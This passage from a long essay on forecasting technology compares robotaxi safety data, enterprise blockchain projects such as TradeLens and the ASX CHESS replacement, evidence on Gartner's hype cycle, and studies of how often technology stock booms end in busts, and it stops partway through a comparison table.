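Waymo's account of its own safety is easy to check, which matters because any company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion. Waymo takes its crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to reanalyze. IIHS researchers read the crash reports, decided for themselves which incidents counted, and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure.

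Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varies by city and type of crash. In the IIHS study, it was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 expected for human drivers. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers probably caused many of them. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, finds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

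There is still little data on deaths. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, but Waymo does not say how many of the three were fatal. It says it has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. At its pace last spring, it would pass 580 million miles around the end of 2027. Even then, the national death rate would be only a rough benchmark, since it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and freeways, and Waymo's comparisons exclude freeways. The cities in its data also get hardly any snow, so the data are of little use for predicting how its cars will perform in a Denver winter.

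When a Waymo car encounters something confusing, it can contact a human agent for more information. Waymo considers this compatible with autonomy because the car still does the driving. Even so, Krafcik's remark about needing some human input has not yet been proved wrong.

Tesla's robotaxi service is far behind what the company promised. In August, Bonk (2026) reported that its cars in Austin appeared to be running without supervision (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The fleet's unsupervised total grew from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In October, Musk declared victory after Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, but Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over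 Waymo*). Tesla had 34 cars to cover its new service area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

On December 2, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Even if all the miles were unsupervised, they would be less than 4% of what RAND's simplest test for deaths requires. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals because only Waymo published its driverless mileage in the years IIHS studied.

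China also has large driverless taxi services. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go cars were giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, and WeRide also operates in Abu Dhabi.

### Years late, but not never

The capability that Google promised did arrive, within limits. Brin predicted it would take five years, but the public service in Phoenix took eight. General Motors expected to offer paid driverless rides in a big city in about two years and needed nearly five. In 2019, Musk predicted robotaxis within a year. Tesla took about seven years to run a fleet without supervisors, and that fleet was far smaller than he had predicted.

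The average of these delays would be a poor estimate of how late AI forecasts usually are. It would leave out unmet promises, such as Lyft's, whose delays are still growing. All seven forecasts also concern one technology, and the forecasters read the same news and competed for the same investors, so the seven are closer to one wrong forecast than to seven independent ones.

The pessimists made mistakes as well. After a decade of missed dates, $100 billion of spending and the shutdown of a leading company, a forecaster in the autumn of 2022 could have concluded that driverless taxis would never succeed. Four years later, people in California were taking about 51,000 Waymo rides a day. The missed dates were a good reason to distrust the next date, but not to think the cars would never work, because Waymo's were improving throughout.

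Waymo's cars drive 51 million miles a quarter, which is still only about 6 of every 100,000 miles driven in America. Financial returns are even more doubtful than adoption. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, and each empty mile costs money without earning a fare. So a forecaster could now call self-driving cars a success in capability, an early success in adoption and, for most people who financed them before 2022, a failure as an investment.

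### What carries over to AI that writes text and code

A self-driving car gets one attempt at each intersection, while a program that writes code can often make several attempts because a computer can run the result and check whether it works. Suppose an AI model solves a programming problem 70% of the time, and a reliable test shows whether it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The failed attempts use a little computing time.

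An imperfect system becomes useful sooner when people can catch its errors before they do harm. A chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong can still help someone who checks the answers, but a taxi that mishandled one intersection in 20 could not carry passengers. Developers can therefore release a language model early and learn from its mistakes as they improve it, whereas Waymo had to reach very high reliability before it could carry paying customers without a driver. A forecaster who applied the robotaxi delay to software that drafts text or code would probably predict useful products later than they arrive.

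But retrying does little good when a model fails for the same reason each time, perhaps because it has misunderstood the request, or when the test misses the fault. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time. Checking every step and retrying each failed step once would raise that to 99%, but only if the checks are reliable and mistaken steps can be undone.

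People can be poor checkers. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 car wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Someone who reviews hundreds of pages of mostly correct AI-written code or contracts may have the same trouble and, when tired, miss an error that appears once in 500 pages.

The robotaxi experience applies fully when an AI's actions are physical, legally binding or hard to reverse. A surgical robot cannot retry a cut, a lawyer cannot easily withdraw a false citation once a judge has read it, and an AI agent cannot easily undo a money transfer or the deletion of a company's records. An impressive demonstration is little evidence of how often such a system fails in unusual cases, so the people responsible will need a long track record before they let it act alone. AI could be drafting most of a hospital's prescriptions years before anyone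 allows it to issue them without a pharmacist.

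## Blockchain

Blockchain's basic software worked early, and Bitcoin has run on it since 2009, but most of the businesses that experimented with it in the late 2010s never found much use for it. By contrast, few people doubted that passengers would want driverless taxis if companies could make them safe.

### What a blockchain does and what it costs

Suppose a fruit grower, a shipping line, a port and a supermarket handle the same crates of mangoes. Each keeps its own records, and when the records disagree, someone has to work out which is right. The four could pay a company they all trust to keep one set of records. A blockchain lets them share one set without such a company. Each firm's computer holds a full copy, and the computers add new entries in batches, called blocks, once they agree on them under fixed rules. Each block includes a short code calculated from the block before it. If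 the port secretly changes an old entry, the codes in its copy no longer match, and the other firms can detect the change.

This protects the records from tampering but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) points out that there may be no way to check whether an entry reflects what happened in the real world. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports that the mangoes stayed cold, all four firms will store the same error.

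The arrangement is also slow. Large companies already keep copies of a database on several computers, but one operator controls them all and mainly has to guard against crashes. A blockchain has to keep working even if some of the computers' owners cheat. *Blockchains vs. Distributed Databases* (Ruan, Loghin and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual requirements when network delays are unpredictable: a system needs 2f + 1 computers to tolerate f that crash, but 3f + 1 to tolerate f that cheat. Tolerating five cheating computers therefore takes 16 in total, compared with 11 for five crashes. The number of messages also grows with the square of the number of computers, so doubling the computers roughly quadruples the traffic.

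*BLOCKBENCH* (Dinh, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared H-Store, a fast database, with three blockchains designed for, or adapted to, private business networks. The fastest blockchain, Hyperledger, processed 1,273 transactions a second on eight servers, while H-Store processed more than 140,000. Hyperledger stopped working beyond 16 servers, though its developers were already replacing the part responsible. Bitcoin, which anyone can join, processed about seven transactions a second.

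Ruan and colleagues object that such a gap may not hold for other kinds of work, and the BLOCKBENCH results support them. When the test switched from simple reading and writing to transfers between bank accounts, the database slowed to less than a sixth of its former speed, while Hyperledger slowed by only about 10%. The database was still nearly 20 times as fast as Hyperledger. A business might accept the slower speed if it had no operator it could trust, but otherwise it would be giving up speed for protection it didn't need.

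### Two booms

Blockchain had two booms, and people often treat them as one. The first was in crypto assets, digital tokens that people bought largely in the hope that their prices would rise. Bitcoin went from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 that December, then lost more than 80% of its value within a year. Many startups raised money by selling their own tokens. Token prices were weak evidence of whether a port or a stock exchange would want a blockchain, since a token's price can rise sharply even if no shipping company uses it.

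The other boom, in business software, took off around 2016. Dinh and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate from that year that blockchains could save $6 billion in capital markets, and a J.P. Morgan forecast that they would start replacing redundant infrastructure by 2020. In 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said blockchain would "do for trusted transactions what the Internet has done for information". She was using the internet, a very successful technology, as her reference class.

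The best-known forecast came from Gartner. In October 2017 its analyst Ali Merji told the news site Unlock (2017) that the business value of blockchain would reach $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030, which implies growth of about 77% a year from 2025 to 2030. Merji also said no practical case studies existed yet.

Gartner gave conflicting versions of this forecast. In July, Gartner (2019) repeated the figure of $176 billion by 2025. Three months later, a press release from Gartner (2019) kept the $3.1 trillion but said half of it would come by 2025. That is about $1.55 trillion, nearly nine times the July figure. Even with 2025 over, it is hard to say how wrong either figure was, because companies don't report "business value". A forecast of the number of paying customers would have been much easier to score.

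Lacity (2018), in *Enterprise Blockchains*, describes billions of dollars of investment and thousands of trials, but very few business applications in live use by the end of 2017. Lacity cites a study of 200 projects, which found that only 5 to 10% of pilots were moving into production.

### TradeLens

IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk announced TradeLens in 2018. It was meant for the whole industry to share the information and documents that follow a container from one company to the next. According to ABI Research, five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it by mid-2019, and together they carried more than half the world's container volume.

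In November 2022 Maersk and IBM decided to close TradeLens, their blockchain platform for global trade. Maersk (2022) said they had built "a viable platform" but had not achieved the industry-wide collaboration it needed, so the platform could not meet its financial targets as an independent business. Maersk did not say how much the project had cost.

The early list of carriers made TradeLens look more successful than it was. A carrier that handles a fifth of the world's containers can join a platform but put only some of its shipments through it, or pay too little to cover the platform's costs, and a count of members would not show this. TradeLens also needed ports, customs offices and freight companies, and each had less reason to join while the others stayed out.

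Some observers judged the technology more favorably. *The closure of TradeLens*, from the Port of Barcelona's PierNext, credits the platform with showing that a blockchain can solve several problems in tracking cargo. ABI Research also says the platform worked, cutting costs and transit times by digitizing the industry's documents. But digitizing documents does not require a blockchain. The savings show that TradeLens was better than paper and email, but not that it was better than an ordinary shared database, which is what a company choosing software would want to know.

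### The Australian stock exchange

When someone sells shares in Australia, a system called CHESS records the change of ownership and settles the payment. The stock exchange's owner, ASX, began looking for a replacement in 2015 and chose a blockchain startup, Digital Asset, to build it in 2017. The Block's *ASX cancels years-long blockchain settlement and clearing system project* (2022) describes that choice as what looked like an early win for blockchain in business. By 2022 the launch had been delayed to late 2024, and ASX hired the consulting firm Accenture to find out what was wrong.

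Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) traces several of the problems to the way a shared ledger handles changes. Suppose a broker's account holds 1,000 shares in a company and two sales from it arrive at nearly the same moment. Both calculations start from 1,000. The first sale to reach the ledger changes the balance, so the second calculation is out of date and has to start again. This happens more often when entries take longer to reach the ledger, and every entry in the new system had to make a long round trip. The developers tried to reduce the clashes by grouping transactions into batches, but the ledger software limited the batch size. In tests with more than 100,000 transactions, settlement failed because of data problems or timed out.

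ASX got little in return for all this. Accenture noted that ASX was already "the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes", which removed many of the benefits of a shared ledger. Brokers didn't need a way to agree among themselves on who owned which shares, because they already relied on ASX to tell them.

In November 2022, ASX paused its blockchain-based replacement for CHESS to reassess the whole project and wrote off A$245–255 million (about US$165–172 million) of software (ASX, 2022). The old CHESS was still running well, according to iTnews' *ASX halts its blockchain-based core replacement*.

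The project also failed for reasons other than blockchain. Accenture found weak testing, poor project management and two companies that disagreed about how much work they had finished. Projects with ordinary databases fail for these reasons too. Unlike TradeLens, the new CHESS never worked well enough to launch, so it was partly a failure of capability. It is still useful evidence about demand, because the slow and complicated part of its design gave users a kind of protection they hardly needed.

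### Stablecoins

Blockchain has since become useful for payments. A stablecoin is a token on a blockchain that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Someone in Singapore can send stablecoins to a supplier abroad within minutes, often for less than a bank would charge, and the supplier can exchange them for ordinary money.

McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* estimates that people and firms made about $390 billion of genuine stablecoin payments in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. Payments between businesses made up about $226 billion. Whale Alert's *Stablecoin payments rise 45% to $482 billion* (2026) reports that the data company Allium counted $482 billion of payments in 2026 through September, 45% more than a year earlier. McKinsey and Allium may count payments differently, so their totals may not be comparable.

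These figures are small next to the headline numbers. Stablecoin transfers total as much as $35 trillion a year, but most of that is trading, automated activity and companies moving money between their own accounts. Only about 1% is payments in the usual sense, and those make up about 0.02% of all payments worldwide. The total also depends heavily on which activity is excluded. Rolfe reports in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* that removing bots and similar activity from Visa's data cut one 30-day total from $4.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion, and even the lower figure includes much besides payments. Investors in the 1990s made a similar mistake when they accepted inflated figures for internet traffic.

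The payments also fall far short of what Gartner forecast. Its $176 billion was the value that the technology would add, whereas the $390 billion is the total amount of money that passed through the system. If stablecoins saved their users a generous 5% on every payment, the gain in 2025 would have been $19.5 billion, about a ninth of the forecast. Other uses of blockchain would add to that, but settling trades, which is what ASX planned to use it for, accounts for only about $8 billion of stablecoin transactions a year, out of $200 trillion settled worldwide. Some asset managers now run tokenized funds, whose shares are entries on a blockchain, and use stablecoins to pay dividends automatically.

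The European Union's requirements for stablecoin issuers took effect in 2024, and the United States passed a stablecoin law in 2025. A broader American bill on crypto markets stalled in September, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Weekly* (2026), so stablecoins have a clearer legal position in the United States than most other crypto assets.

PYMNTS's *Circle's $13.9 Trillion Stablecoin Paradox* (2026) reports that use of the leading issuer's stablecoins is growing faster than its earnings. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the total supply of stablecoins could reach $3 trillion by 2030. Supply was about $305 billion in the fall of 2026, roughly the same as at the start of the year, and would have to grow almost tenfold in about four years to reach that level.

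Stablecoins had two advantages over TradeLens. They compete with international bank transfers, which can be slow and expensive, and two firms can start using them without waiting for the rest of their industry. Users still have to trust a company such as Circle to hold the dollars behind the tokens, though business blockchains were originally supposed to make that kind of company unnecessary.

### What a forecaster could have checked in 2017

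Someone who wanted to know in 2017 whether businesses would adopt blockchains could have started by looking for paying users. Gartner had surveyed more than 3,000 chief information officers, and Gartner (2018) found that only 1% reported any adoption, while 77% had no interest or no plans to look into it. Including those with short-term plans or experiments raised the share to 9%, compared with 25% who had deployed AI or were about to, according to Gartner (2017). A year later, the blockchain figure had risen only to 11% (Gartner, 2019), although Gartner was forecasting trillions of dollars in value from the technology.

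The forecaster could also have asked what a blockchain did better than the tool a company already had. The BLOCKBENCH measurements came out in March 2017, and Dinh and colleagues concluded that the performance gap was too large for blockchains to displace databases. But some users might gladly give up speed to avoid depending on an operator, so the forecaster also needed to look for such users. Yaga and colleagues describe a flowchart by two Swiss computer scientists that helps companies decide whether they need a blockchain, and most of its paths end in "no". They observe that many companies had decided to use a blockchain before they had a purpose for it, and were still looking for one.

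Lacity saw much of the same evidence and remained optimistic, arguing that early failures and slow progress are normal for a new technology. This is a fair point, since the main software for business blockchains was only a year or two old. But the same argument could be used to excuse almost any failure, and the comparison with the internet supported it only weakly. At the end of 1999, about eight years after the web opened to the public, online shops made only a tiny share of retail sales, but they had real customers. Bitcoin was also about eight years old in 2017, and Dinh and colleagues could find no established use for blockchains apart from cryptocurrency.

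A forecaster using these checks would have been right about TradeLens and ASX but could easily have missed stablecoins. Merji, who was skeptical of much of the hype, thought blockchain was most relevant to governments and supply chains and doubted that it was practical for cross-border payments. Payments then grew, and the largest supply-chain project closed. Low demand in one year is good evidence about the next few years and about uses people have already tried, but weaker evidence about uses nobody has built yet.

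Business blockchains belong in a reference class with other products that worked but had few buyers. They can help forecasters estimate how often companies abandon a fashionable tool after a trial. They have little bearing on whether AI will be able to do a given task, because the main doubt about blockchains was whether anyone needed what they did. Someone who expects AI to go the same way can check whether customers keep paying after the trial, and whether AI does the job better or more cheaply than the person or program doing it now.

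## Does the Gartner hype cycle describe real technologies?

The Gartner hype cycle is a five-stage curve that rises to a peak of excitement, falls into a trough and then climbs to steady use. The blockchain critic David Gerard complains that promoters regularly used it to excuse disappointing projects, because on the curve a slump comes just before a recovery. AI skeptics can use the same curve to argue that chatbots are at the peak and must soon fall. Both arguments assume that technologies generally follow the curve, which may not be true.

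### How Gartner places a technology

The idea is older than Gartner's version. In 1992 Howard Fosdick wrote in a small magazine for corporate computing staff that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to them. Fosdick had no figures to back this up, according to Gerard, and did not assume that every technology would succeed. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph in 1995.

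Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain that analysts place each technology by a "consensus assessment of hype and maturity". They rely mainly on the amount of hype at first, and later give more weight to how well the products work and how many people use them. As rough benchmarks, adoption is typically below 5% of potential users when the climb out of the trough begins and about 30% when the final plateau starts. But the report gives no formula for combining hype with maturity. A technology can also have several positions at once. In 2003 speech recognition was further along in call centers than on desktop computers, so Gartner could put it on the upward slope on one chart and in the trough on another.

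Outsiders can see these positions but can't recalculate them. WHYY's *Believe the hype* put the price of a full report at $7,500, with a one-page synopsis free online. The web page for Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* calls the chart "an objective map" based on research, surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients. A notice at the bottom of the page describes Gartner's publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact". The notice is probably there for legal reasons, but it also fairly describes a consensus among analysts.

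### Two curves added together

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the hype cycle as the sum of two curves. A bell-shaped curve represents excitement, which rises quickly and then fades. An S-shaped curve represents the technology's maturity, which increases slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The table uses invented scores to show how the two curves combine.

| Year | Excitement | Maturity, if the technology succeeds | Total, if it succeeds | Total, if it never matures |
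|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The successful technology has the familiar peak, trough and recovery. Between years 2 and 4 its total falls from 85 to 30, even though its maturity quadruples. For a forecaster, then, a falling total doesn't necessarily mean that a technology is getting worse or has stopped improving.

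The fall is also a poor predictor of failure. By year 3, the total has dropped from 85 to 50 for the technology that will succeed and from 80 to 40 for the one that won't. The recovery in the first case comes entirely from the maturity curve, so anyone who predicts a recovery has to show that the technology is maturing.

A technology can also succeed without going through a trough. If maturity had reached 30, 70 and 100 in years 2, 3 and 4, the total would have stayed at 110 throughout. Linden and Fenn allow for this with a "fast-track" category, which includes instant messaging and text messages. These technologies spread within two to four years and skipped both the peak and the trough.

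### What happened when people checked

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy companies and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They then tested three of these more closely: tidal power, solar panels and a type of power plant that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each one, they counted news articles to measure visibility and online searches to measure interest. After comparing the results with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and proposed that Gartner adopt a mathematical model to quantify its assessments.

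Three technologies are a small sample, and seven years may be too short to see the full cycle. Linden and Fenn allow one or two decades for slow technologies, and power plants are slow to build. The study is stronger as a criticism of how Gartner places technologies on the curve than as proof that energy technologies don't follow it.

In a later paper, *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data did not consistently fit Gartner's reports. They still suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

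The broadest check is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), a retrospective of Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies by Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, but according to a summary by TechRecipe, only a few, such as cloud computing, 3D printing and electronic ink, had developed roughly as the curve would predict. Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted by Gerard).

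Individual histories vary widely. Speech recognition seemed almost mature on the first chart, from 1995, but took decades longer. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public discussion. Quantum computing was more than a decade away in 2000, and Mullany wrote 16 years later that it probably still was, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017). *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary on a networking blog, lists two more of Mullany's lessons, that many technologies die and that others progress when nobody is paying attention.

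Mullany's review was informal, and another reader of the same charts might have counted a few more successes. But Gartner chose the technologies and placed them on a curve that always had the same shape, which should have biased the charts in favor of the hype cycle. Few technologies moved along the curve in order even so, and that counts against the hype cycle.

Some evidence does support the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) remarks that few researchers had managed to confirm the curve experimentally, then shows that publications about OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many phone screens, roughly match it. But OLEDs succeeded, and one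 success can't show how often technologies fail to recover.

A forecaster would most like to know what share of technologies at the peak go on to succeed. Dahlen (2025) writes that six or more technologies reach the peak each year and that only 31% of those at this stage ever enter mainstream use, after seven years or more on average. At that rate, about two of each year's six would eventually succeed, which is hard to reconcile with Kaivo-oja's result unless the two counts cover quite different technologies. Dahlen is a business blogger, so the 31% deserves little weight. Even a sound figure would only give a base rate for adoption, which is different from capability.

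### Why the curve is hard to test

Testing the curve requires following each technology from year to year, which Gartner's charts make difficult. Some technologies vanish between editions, and Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the upward slope in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. Others change names, as brain–computer interfaces did when they appeared under "human augmentation". When a technology disappears, a researcher has to decide whether it failed, became too ordinary to list or merged with something else. The curve would look worse than it is if every disappearance were counted as a failure, and better if they were all left out.

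The height of the curve also has no fixed scale. Gartner labeled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003 and now says it measures expectations. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. For example, a fatal crash makes self-driving cars more visible but lowers what people expect of them.

The timetable has also changed. In 2003 a normal technology took five to eight years to complete the cycle, while Gartner now says that three to five is common. Critics and supporters can disagree about whether a technology that has spent six years in the trough has failed or is just slow.

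Linden and Fenn also describe enough special cases to cover almost any history:

- "Phoenix" technologies go through excitement and disappointment again and again.
- "Ghost" technologies basically work but have too few interested users, which would be a good description of TradeLens.
- "Extinct" technologies become obsolete before they reach the plateau, usually because a competitor replaces them.
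- "Embedded" technologies stop being a separate category and survive as features of other products.

Each of these things does happen. But the report also says that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through enthusiasm and disillusionment, and if every exception has its own category, it is hard to say what would count against that claim. The report lists video on demand both as a ghost and as a technology that seems to be perpetually emerging. Streaming later became one of the main ways people watch television, which a forecaster in 2003 would not have expected from either label.

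Mullany blames hindsight bias and survivor bias for making the hype cycle more convincing than it should be. People remember their old predictions as better than they were, and they easily forget failed technologies because the successful ones are what they see around them. Few people remember emergent computing, for example, while almost anyone can recall the internet's boom, crash and recovery.

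### Where Gartner has put AI

In 2003 Linden and Fenn classed both AI and "intelligent agents", programs that act on a user's behalf, as phoenix technologies. They also cited AI as a technology whose science-fiction appeal far exceeded what it could do, which was a fair assessment at the time.

Agents had already been through one boom. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article in which the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that any information-based company that failed to invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, Nwana and a colleague wrote that the expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen think the companies that did invest may have fared worst. They add that this proves nothing about today's agents, because the technology around them has changed so much.

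Machine learning reached Gartner's peak of inflated expectations in August 2016, with blockchain close behind on the same chart, as Bushell-Embling (2016) reported in *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*. The next year, researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models. Someone who took the peak to mean that machine learning had nearly run its course would have missed its most important advances. Blockchain, however, went on to disappoint most of the businesses that tried it, so two technologies in almost the same position on the chart had very different futures.

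Generative AI was on one of Gartner's charts by 2020, according to *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024). In August 2023 Gartner put it at the peak. Linden and Fenn had written that a technology at the peak usually performs poorly and has almost no users, but many millions of people were already using ChatGPT. In August 2024 Goldman predicted a painful but healthy loss of status for the technology. The following month OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which was far better at competition mathematics than the company's earlier models.

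Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the transcript of an undated talk, describes generative AI as past the peak, under the heading "Generative AI in the Trough". According to Gartner (2025), AI agents and "AI-ready data" were at the peak by August 2025. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced that experimental language models had achieved gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. So generative AI was losing favor with businesses while making some of its fastest progress in mathematics.

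According to the software training company Enterprise DNA, agents were still at the peak in 2026 on a chart of more than 30 agent technologies. The company says that the benefits of early projects are real but that many projects will stall before they become dependable. This may well be right, but agents could handle much longer tasks in 2026 than a year earlier, and their position at the peak does not reflect that improvement.

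Gartner's analysts have good reasons to look at things other than AI capability. According to Gartner (2026), the main question of the year is whether a company can account for what its AI does and costs, and no longer whether it can build with AI. A bank might abandon an AI agent because it can't audit the agent's decisions, and its disappointment would be relevant to a forecast of how many banks will use agents next year. But a curve of expectations doesn't measure what models can do, so it is little help in predicting which problems the next model will solve.

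### A guide to when to buy

Gartner presents the curve mainly as a guide to when to adopt a technology. It tells clients who can tolerate risk that they may gain by moving early, and advises more cautious ones to insist on a sound analysis of costs and benefits first. Linden and Fenn say companies should not buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has disappointed people. They recommend other tools, such as scorecards, for choosing between technologies.

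This advice can be good even if most technologies don't follow the curve. Early products are often expensive and hard to use. Linden and Fenn mention that Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although the chips inside would probably eventually cost about $5. A company with no urgent need for wireless headsets could wait for the price to fall and for other buyers to discover the faults, without knowing whether Bluetooth was at a peak or in a trough.

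Gartner's defense is weaker when people use the curve to predict a recovery. Gerard notes that Gartner's 2018 guide includes the label "obsolete before plateau", so its analysts accept that some technologies will never recover. A company that buys during the trough because it expects the slope to come next is relying on a pattern that Mullany did not find in most of the charts. Users who can say from experience that a product works are better evidence, and Fosdick had pointed to them in 1992.

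The old charts are also useful as a historical record because they show what professional analysts expected in a particular year, before anyone knew the outcome. A historian who wants to know whether people in 1995 thought speech recognition was nearly finished can look at that year's chart instead of relying on later recollections.

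## What large samples of technology booms say about share prices

Share prices show what investors would pay for a stake in a technology, whereas Gartner's charts show what analysts expected of it. Share prices also cover far more technologies than anyone could study one by one. Economists, bank analysts and the publisher of an investment newsletter have all used them to estimate how technology booms end. Their estimates come closer to real base rates than the histories of railways or the internet do, but only for investment returns. They put the chance of a bust anywhere from about one in six to three in four.

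### Technologies with and without bubbles

A list of famous bubbles, like a list of hyped failures, is of little use on its own. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore also included technologies that never had a bubble. They found no earlier study that systematically compared technologies with and without bubbles.

Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. (Some sources say 88, but Goldfarb and Kirsch give 58.) They took the innovations from research on "long waves", decades-long swings in economic activity. Other scholars had compiled that list for a different purpose, which made it harder for Goldfarb and Kirsch to favor cases that suited their theory. Lasers, Freon and FM radio became major businesses without a bubble, while aircraft, transistors and broadcast radio each had one. No single database of share prices covered the whole period, so Goldfarb and Kirsch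 built some indices from original records. They also read old newspapers to learn what people had expected of each technology.

They identify four factors that together make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about which companies will profit from the technology, and how.
- Pure-play firms, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology, so that investors can bet on it directly.
- Novice investors, who are more likely to rely on what others tell them.
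- A persuasive story that leads many people to expect the same future. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic helped to create one for aviation.

Many investors in the dot-com years, including professionals, were novices. Venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

The test gives each technology a score from 0 to 8 based on the four factors. In 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8. Two of AI's closest matches are aviation and broadcast radio, whose bubbles both burst in 1929.

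This is less impressive than it looks because two of the four factors, novices and an identifiable story, are part of the authors' definition of a bubble, which is what the factors are supposed to predict. It would be more useful to know how well the score predicts any large rise and fall in prices. The other two factors are not part of the definition, so an 8 is still a reason to take the risk of a crash seriously, but it doesn't indicate when prices might fall or how far.

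### How often a sharp rise ends in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for work on asset prices, dislikes the word "bubble". In 2013 he challenged other economists to predict the next bubble, according to Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, which draws on an American radio program. Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School accepted.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) searched US data since 1926 for industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 fell by 40% or more within the next two years. This method let them measure how often crashes followed booms without having to decide which prices were justified.

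Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of the evidence on AI shares, that a higher risk of a crash does not necessarily mean lower average returns. An industry's shares may therefore be worth holding despite a 53% chance of a crash. If half of such industries fell by 40% and the other half rose by 60%, the average result would be a gain of 10%. An investor who sold every time would avoid all the crashes but do worse than one who held on. Fama was therefore partly right, since a sharp rise signals a higher risk of a crash but is a poor guide to the average return.

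Ruchir Sharma, an investor and columnist, applies similar evidence to AI in *The four 'O's that shape a bubble* (2026). He cites a finding that the chance of a crash exceeds 50% once the industry at the center of a mania has beaten the market by a wide enough margin. He adds that in major bubbles, such as gold in the 1970s and the internet in the 1990s, prices rose tenfold after inflation over 10 to 15 years, and that US technology shares recently did the same. This second comparison covers only bubbles, so judging whether a tenfold rise signals one would also require knowing how many such rises lasted.

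The financial historian William Goetzmann of Yale University studied entire stock markets. Of those that doubled in a single year after adjusting for inflation, 6.9% halved in the next year and 17.2% halved within five years. He thinks comparing a boom with famous crashes can be misleading, because when prices soar people remember 1929 and 2000 and forget the booms that were not followed by a crash.

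### Booms that required heavy construction

AI companies are spending heavily on data centers, so earlier booms that needed a physical buildout might seem a better match. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarizes Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 such booms, and three in four ended in a bust. His examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

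About 37.5% of the booms led to a fall of 58% or more. Busts followed 75% of the booms, and 58% was the median fall among those busts, so half of them were milder.

According to Warren and Gildea, AI resembles the past busts in two ways: investors can buy shares in pure-play AI companies, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. It differs in that companies in the past busts built before they had enough paying customers, while AI's revenue has so far kept up with the cost of the data centers in service.

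The three studies that give a rate for busts define both booms and busts differently.

| Study | Boom | Bust | Booms that ended in a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
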